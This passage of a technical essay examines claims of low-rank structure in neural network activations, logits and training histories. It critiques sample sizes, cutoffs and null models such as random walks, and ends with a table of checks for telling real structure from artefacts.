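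A random output matrix would also cause some decline. If the head outputs varied equally in all directions, a square matrix of independent noise would give outputs with an entropy effective rank of about 80% of the dimensions, because many of its singular values are close to zero. The same calculation gives about 96% for a feed-forward block's down-projection, which is rectangular (4,096 by 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B). Matrix shape may therefore explain part of the difference between attention and feed-forward outputs, but it doesn't fully explain the measured 60%, which is well below 80%.

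### A sharp drop measured on 200 prompts

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) reported a much larger drop. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath argued that many different steering vectors have the same effect because most activation directions don't influence the output.

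As part of their evidence, they recorded activations for 200 prompts at three layers of two models and counted the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 57 to 63 out of 4,096, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had 116 to 139 out of 2,048. The remaining singular values were close to zero.

The sample is too small to show that the remaining dimensions are unused. The paper takes each activation from one position in a prompt, usually the last. If the researchers did so here, the sample had 200 vectors, and the centred matrix could have at most 199 non-zero singular values. In any network of Llama's width, at least 95% of the dimensions, or about 3,900, would then look empty whether or not the network used them. This limit doesn't explain why the counts were as low as 57.

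The cutoff of 0.01 is also a problem because it is absolute. The singular values of a covariance matrix are variances, so multiplying all activations by 10 would multiply the singular values by 100 and could push many more above the cutoff. The higher counts in Qwen may partly reflect larger activations. The paper's percentages of empty dimensions also don't match its counts. With 57 of 4,096 dimensions in use, 98.6% would be empty, but the paper gives 94.3%, which would be correct for 1,000 dimensions. The other five entries have the same discrepancy.

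Larger samples give a very different result. With 10 million vectors, Wang and colleagues found that the effective rank of the residual stream was around 90% of its full dimension, or about 3,700 dimensions in the base version of the same Llama model. They used a different measure, but that can hardly explain the whole difference between 3,700 and 60.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested behaviour by adding random directions perpendicular to the steering vector and scoring the generated text with classifiers for five traits, such as politeness. The classifier scores usually changed little, but the token scores changed substantially. In Llama, the perpendicular directions moved the token scores 54% to 84% as much as the steering vector did, and in Qwen 85% to 105% as much. If the activation space had only 57 important dimensions, a random direction would have about 98.6% of its squared length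 in the unimportant ones and should have had a much smaller effect.

The classifiers show that many directions have little effect on a particular trait, but the token scores show that these directions still have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little activation variance are the same as those that don't affect the output. Even if activations barely vary along a direction across 200 ordinary prompts, adding a vector along it can have a large effect.

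### Low-rank predictions without a gap

A network's predictions can have low-rank structure even when no gap appears. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied the structure of predictions in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, without decomposing any weights. They built a matrix with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the model's score for that token after the opening and continuation, minus the average score over all tokens.

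If this matrix had rank 100, 100 numbers for each opening would determine the model's predictions after any of the continuations. The model's width limits the rank for a single next token, but not when the continuations vary, so low rank here would be a property of the learned function.

The researchers used up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations, keeping the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. In OLMo-7b, the singular values followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.536. Under this law, the first value is only 1.45 times the second, so there is no leading group. If the law held exactly for 10,000 singular values, the first five would account for about 30% of the squared norm and the first 500 for about 76%.

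If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of components is enough for a given relative error however large the matrix grows, but below 0.5 the number needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so training seems to have created the low-rank structure. With that exponent, the first 500 of 10,000 components would hold only about 42% of the squared norm.

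But a fixed number of components can still be enormous. With an exponent of 0.536, an infinitely large matrix would need about 8,600 components to capture half of its squared norm and around 40 trillion to capture 90%. The fitted exponent is also only slightly above 0.5, so a small error in it could change the conclusion for very large matrices.

Squared norm may be too strict a measure, because errors in token scores don't always change the probabilities much. Golowich and colleagues also measured the difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those from a low-rank approximation of the matrix. In OLMo-7b, this difference fell steadily as they increased the rank from 5 to 500, following a similar power law for matrices of several sizes. This is better evidence for compressible behaviour than a gap in one weight matrix. But it doesn't identify a small set of directions inside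 the network, since the matrix describes relations between texts and many sets of weights could produce it.

### Different texts, different directions

A network might use few directions for any one text but nearly all of them across many texts. For example, if it used ten directions for each text and never reused any, it would use 4,000 for 400 texts. Finding that it uses few directions for one text is therefore weak evidence that the whole network is low-rank.

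tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tried to measure this in a blog post. The method combines the vectors from all layers and tokens of one text into a matrix and computes its singular vectors. It then restricts what every layer adds to the residual stream to the first n of these directions, and looks for the smallest n at which the model finds the text as likely as before. For one short passage about the meaning of life, n was 1,886 out of 4,096.

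This number may depend mainly on the length of the passage. The passage has roughly 70 tokens and the model has 32 layers, so the matrix has about 2,300 rows and its rank can't be higher than that. A longer passage could give a higher number. The restricted model also wrote ungrammatical sentences when it generated new text, so preserving one passage's probability didn't preserve the model's behaviour.

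The subspaces for four different texts overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes. On average, two random subspaces with dimensions a and b share ab/4,096 dimensions, and the measured overlaps matched this to within about 1%. This was surprising because the network should have used some of the same knowledge of language for all the texts.

A larger test used 1,291 texts generated by the model. For each direction, it added up the share of the direction's squared length that lay in each text's subspace. Even the least-used direction had a total of about 625, nearly half of the maximum of 1,291. tailcalled concluded that each direction was used by at least half the texts and that the model has no dimensions reserved for particular domains. But a total of 625 could also mean that every text's subspace contains about half of the direction's squared length. Also, most of the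 texts were mathematics problems, so they could hardly reveal dimensions reserved for other subjects.

The post reports a null result from a few days of work and offers several explanations. The model may use superposition, its skills may be general enough to apply to all texts, or combining all the layers may have obscured directions whose meanings differ between layers. Using a separate matrix for each layer would test the last explanation. Using texts of equal length from many subjects would remove two other weaknesses of the experiment.

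## How do the checks work out on one disputed case?

The checks also apply to the history of a network's training. In *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, a work-in-progress forum post, the author trained a small network on MNIST for two epochs (passes through the data) and saved the gradient at each of about 2,000 steps. Decomposing the whole matrix crashed the computer, so the author sampled 400 steps at random. Over ten runs, an average of 92.5 singular values were above 10% of the largest, with a standard deviation of 11.6.

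The author expected about 2,000 non-zero singular values if nothing interesting was going on, and 92.5 is only 4.6% of that. But a sample of 400 gradients can give at most 400 non-zero singular values, and 92.5 is 23% of that. On the author's scale, a result below 10% would be very interesting, while one between 20% and 60% would not be particularly useful. The graph hardly changed when the sample grew from 300 steps to 400, so the count might stay low for all 2,000, but nobody in the thread tested this. There was also no gap between the singular values at the cutoff. The author estimated that a 15% cutoff would give about 40 singular values and a 5% cutoff about 200.

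In one reply, a commenter described a more extreme result from the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues had studied. A 400 by 226,825 matrix from its training had only five singular values above the same cutoff. The commenter called the 400 rows "datapoints", but they were almost certainly saved copies of the weights, because the commenter also mentioned 400 checkpoints, one for every 100 training steps. The number of columns fits too. A one-layer transformer with that network's dimensions has 226,816 trainable parameters, and the 3 by 3 mask that stops positions from attending to later ones would account for the other nine columns. Software can store such a mask with the weights but computes no gradient for it.

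So the count of 92.5 describes the steps of one network's training, while the count of five describes the positions another network passed through. The two counts need different null models, and comparing them directly makes little sense.

### The mean

The same commenter asked whether the author had subtracted the mean, and the author had not. As with activations, the mean can dominate an uncentred matrix of saved weights. For example, if every checkpoint differs from the starting weights by at most 5% of their length, the second singular value is at most about 5% of the first, so only the first passes the 10% cutoff, whatever the network learned.

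The mean is easier to interpret in a gradient matrix. With plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, the average gradient points from the final weights back to the initial ones, so centring removes the net direction of training. The mean could explain only one of the 92.5 components. Centring might raise the count, because the cutoff is relative to the largest singular value and would fall if centring reduced that value.

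The commenter did not say whether the 400 checkpoints were centred, which matters for interpreting their first component.

### Updates that shrink

Another commenter suggested that the leading components might simply be the early updates, since updates get smaller during training. In the commenter's example, there are 1,000 updates, each perpendicular to all the others, and the n-th has length 1/n. The singular values are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and ten of them reach the 10% cutoff even though the updates have nothing in common. The author also reported ten singular vectors from a simpler network trained on an algorithmic task. The match may be a coincidence, but the count alone can't rule out this explanation.

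The count depends on how fast the updates shrink. Unrelated updates of equal length would all pass the cutoff, and updates that shrink as 1/√n would give a count of 100, close to the 92.5 from MNIST. But 1/√n shrinkage fits the experiment poorly. The author sampled steps at random, and the count would range from about 20 if the earliest sampled step were step 1 to about 200 if it were step 10, far more variation than the author found. Gradients that shrank more slowly at first could still explain a stable count.

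Dropping the early steps is a direct test. Without its first 100 updates, the commenter's example has lengths from 1/101 to 1/1,000, and all 900 remaining updates pass the cutoff. If the gradients stayed within a few directions, the count above the cutoff would remain low. Scaling every gradient to length one before the decomposition is a similar test that keeps all the steps. The author agreed that dropping early steps would test the idea, but reported no result.

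### Saved weights and random walks

Unrelated updates are the wrong null model for the modular-addition checkpoints, because each checkpoint contains the sum of all the updates before it. Neighbouring checkpoints are therefore similar even if the updates are not. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the spectrum of a random walk, in which every step is an independent random vector. For a long walk with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component explains a share of

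6/(π²k²)

of the variance. The first explains 61%, the second 15%, and the first five together 89%.

The variance is concentrated because the walk's position changes slowly, so a few slow waves describe its path well. Along the k-th component, the position follows a cosine that completes k/2 cycles over the walk. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. So a smooth curve with a turning point in such a plot is not evidence that training had distinct phases.

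The singular values of the centred walk are proportional to 1/k, so ten of them pass the 10% cutoff. Without centring, a walk that starts from zero has singular values proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9, 1/11 and so on, so five pass. Non-zero starting weights would enlarge the first component and could only lower this count. Weights that wandered at random could therefore have produced the commenter's five. If an analyst stacked the steps of the same walk instead of its positions, nearly all the singular values would pass.

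Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also trained a real network, ResNet-50-v2, for 150,000 steps. It is an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The training run's components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, particularly near the end of training. In the published version, they add a small MNIST network and conclude that all their training runs resembled a random walk with drift, meaning a constant push in one direction.

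*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) compares small transformers trained on modular arithmetic with a random-walk null, using three random seeds. In the networks that grokked, the first component of the attention weights' history explained 68% to 83% of the variance, at least five standard deviations above the null. A random walk with steady drift would also produce these shares if the drift covered about 0.7 to 1.7 times the distance of the random part, and most training that makes progress has some drift. The comparison therefore rules out a walk without drift, but it is weaker support for the conclusion that the weights' path is "essentially one-dimensional".

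A better null model copies the sizes of the real steps. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, shuffled the step lengths of each optimisation path and gave the steps random directions. With a 135-million-parameter model, the real paths needed 13.1 components to explain 99% of the variance, only slightly fewer than the null model's 14.7. Much of the low dimensionality in the small model could therefore come from adding up steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, the real paths needed 82.8 components, compared with 51.3 for the null model, so the large model's paths were less concentrated than a random walk.

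### New seeds and held-out steps

The small standard deviation over the author's ten runs is evidence that the count was stable, but not that the directions were. It is unclear whether the author retrained the network for each run or only drew new steps from the same training. If each run used a new seed, comparing singular vectors entry by entry would not work, because different neurons may serve the same function in different runs. One has to compare what the components do, although that can also vary with the seed, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' networks, which learned different frequencies from different seeds.

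The pattern can also depend on the task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked the first component's share of the variance in weight histories. On a task with nested brackets, this share fell from about 87% to 52%, starting before the network generalised. On SCAN, where the task is to translate commands into actions, the share kept rising while the network generalised.

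The author measured how much of the gradients from held-out steps the singular vectors failed to capture, and described a remainder of about 1 as low. This can't be judged without the gradients' lengths, because if a typical gradient had length 1, the singular vectors captured almost nothing. The captured share of each gradient's squared length would be a better measure. The held-out steps should also come from a separate stretch of training, because neighbouring steps may have similar gradients.

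A stricter control compares gradients from the same step. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, split a batch of text in two, computed a weight matrix's gradient on each half, and compared the 128 leading singular vectors of the two gradients. Each SVD is of a single gradient instead of a history, but the control works the same way. In Pythia-160M, only about 39 of the 128 directions agreed between the halves. The distance between the two subspaces was 73% of the maximum, compared with 74% for subspaces from different points in training, so most of the apparent movement during training was sampling noise.

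The directions that disagreed were not pure noise, however. Averaging N gradients should shrink pure noise by a factor of √N, but the tail shrank only by about the fourth root of N. At that rate, averaging 16 gradients would cut the tail to about half its size, while pure noise would fall to a quarter. Thomas also found no gap near the 128th singular value, where neighbouring values differed by only about 0.5%, so even directions that contain signal mix easily.

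### Matching the components to the algorithm

Researchers understood the final modular-addition network's algorithm in detail, so the network's five components can be compared with a known structure. According to the commenter, the first component was dense in the Fourier basis, meaning it contained many frequencies. The commenter was fairly sure that it represented memorisation. The other four were sparse, but they were hard to interpret even with this knowledge of the algorithm.

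The sparseness is much better evidence than the count. A random walk can produce five large components, but their directions would spread over all 56 frequencies. The four sparse components must be related to the learned algorithm, though they may not be separate parts of it. The final weights are concentrated on a few frequencies, so a component that records movement towards them will be sparse too. There are also only four sparse components, but we would expect five if each of the network's five frequencies had developed at its own time. Perhaps one fell below the cutoff, or two frequencies grew together and shared a component.

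Random starting weights also contain every frequency, so if the commenter didn't centre the checkpoints, the first component may instead be mostly the average weight vector, including whatever remained of the starting weights. The component's cosine similarity with the starting weights would help to settle this.

### Removing a component

The commenter's best evidence was that subtracting the first component from the model improved its generalisation. We would expect this if the component stored memorised answers that interfered with the general rule, but leftover starting weights could interfere in the same way. The commenter gave no figures and mentioned no control.

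Projecting out a random direction is a weak control because it changes almost nothing. In 226,825 dimensions, the weights' component along such a direction is typically only about 0.2% of their length. A fairer control would subtract a random vector as long as the component that the commenter removed. A second control could subtract the part of the weights that lies along their starting values.

In one of Xu's experiments, a random control changes the conclusion. Xu trained on two batches in both orders and took the difference between the resulting weights, which reflects the curvature of the loss. These differences were almost perpendicular to the 24 leading directions of the training history, and Xu concluded that the curvature lay outside them. But in a space of 290,000 dimensions, almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a given set of 24 directions. The leading directions captured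 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the differences as random directions did, so the curvature lay along them more than chance would predict.

Another test is to keep only the leading components. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) did this with networks that had grokked, and five components of the training history recovered 93% to 99% of the original accuracy. However, if the analyst adds the mean back, five components also reproduce the end point of a random walk with a squared error of only about 4% of the squared distance from start to finish. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network followed an unusually low-dimensional path.

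### Does learning happen in the leading directions?

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) computed the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. In classifiers with ten classes, the gradient soon lay almost entirely within the ten leading directions, and the space they span changed little over long periods. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the gradient's squared length, so the part of the gradient with most of the squared length should account for most of the decrease. They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this subspace, but left a direct test to later work.

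*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) reports that test on small image and text classifiers. The researchers trained each network normally until the leading directions held more than 95% of the gradient's length. When they then projected every update onto those directions, the loss stopped falling. When they removed those directions from every update, training continued as well as before.

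They explain the result with a loss shaped like a narrow valley:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. At the example's learning rate of 0.0001, a step without noise would shrink x by 10% and y by only 0.01%, so x would soon approach zero. However, the random choice of training data pushes x by about 0.005 either way at every step. This keeps the gradient pointing mostly along x, even though the lasting progress is along y. In real networks, the alignment disappeared as soon as training switched from random batches to the full training set.

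The same example shows why gradients and saved weights can have different leading directions. The gradients are largest along x, so x dominates their SVD. The weights only jitter along x but move steadily along y, so y dominates the SVD of the saved weights. Gur-Ari and colleagues' illustrative solvable model has no slow direction like y, because its loss is exactly flat outside the leading subspace.

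*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) later found the same result in training that combines updates from several workers. *BSFA* (2025) also found it by separately scaling the parts of each update inside and outside the leading directions. Training speed depended strongly on the outside part and hardly at all on the inside part. But in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks often became unstable at larger learning rates when their updates left out the leading directions from the start of training. These directions may therefore help keep training stable even if they do little to lower the loss.

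These experiments used the Hessian's directions, not the singular vectors of a stored gradient history, so they don't settle the MNIST case. The post's author proposed a more direct test, training with the low-rank version of the gradients and looking at the loss, but reported no result.

| Check | Explanation it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | The first component is only the average gradient or weight vector | The component remains |
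| Drop early steps, or scale gradients to equal length | Early updates were simply larger | The count stays low |
| Compare saved weights with a random walk, with and without drift | Adding up steps concentrates any path | The shares of variance differ clearly from both walks |
| Train with new seeds | The result is an accident of one run | Components with the same role appear again |
| Use held-out steps and separate batches | The directions fit sampling noise | They capture far more of the new gradients than random directions do |
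| Compare with a known structure | The components are unrelated to what the network learned | They are concentrated on the expected frequencies |
| Subtract a random vector of equal length | Any change of that size has the same effect | Only removing the component has the effect |
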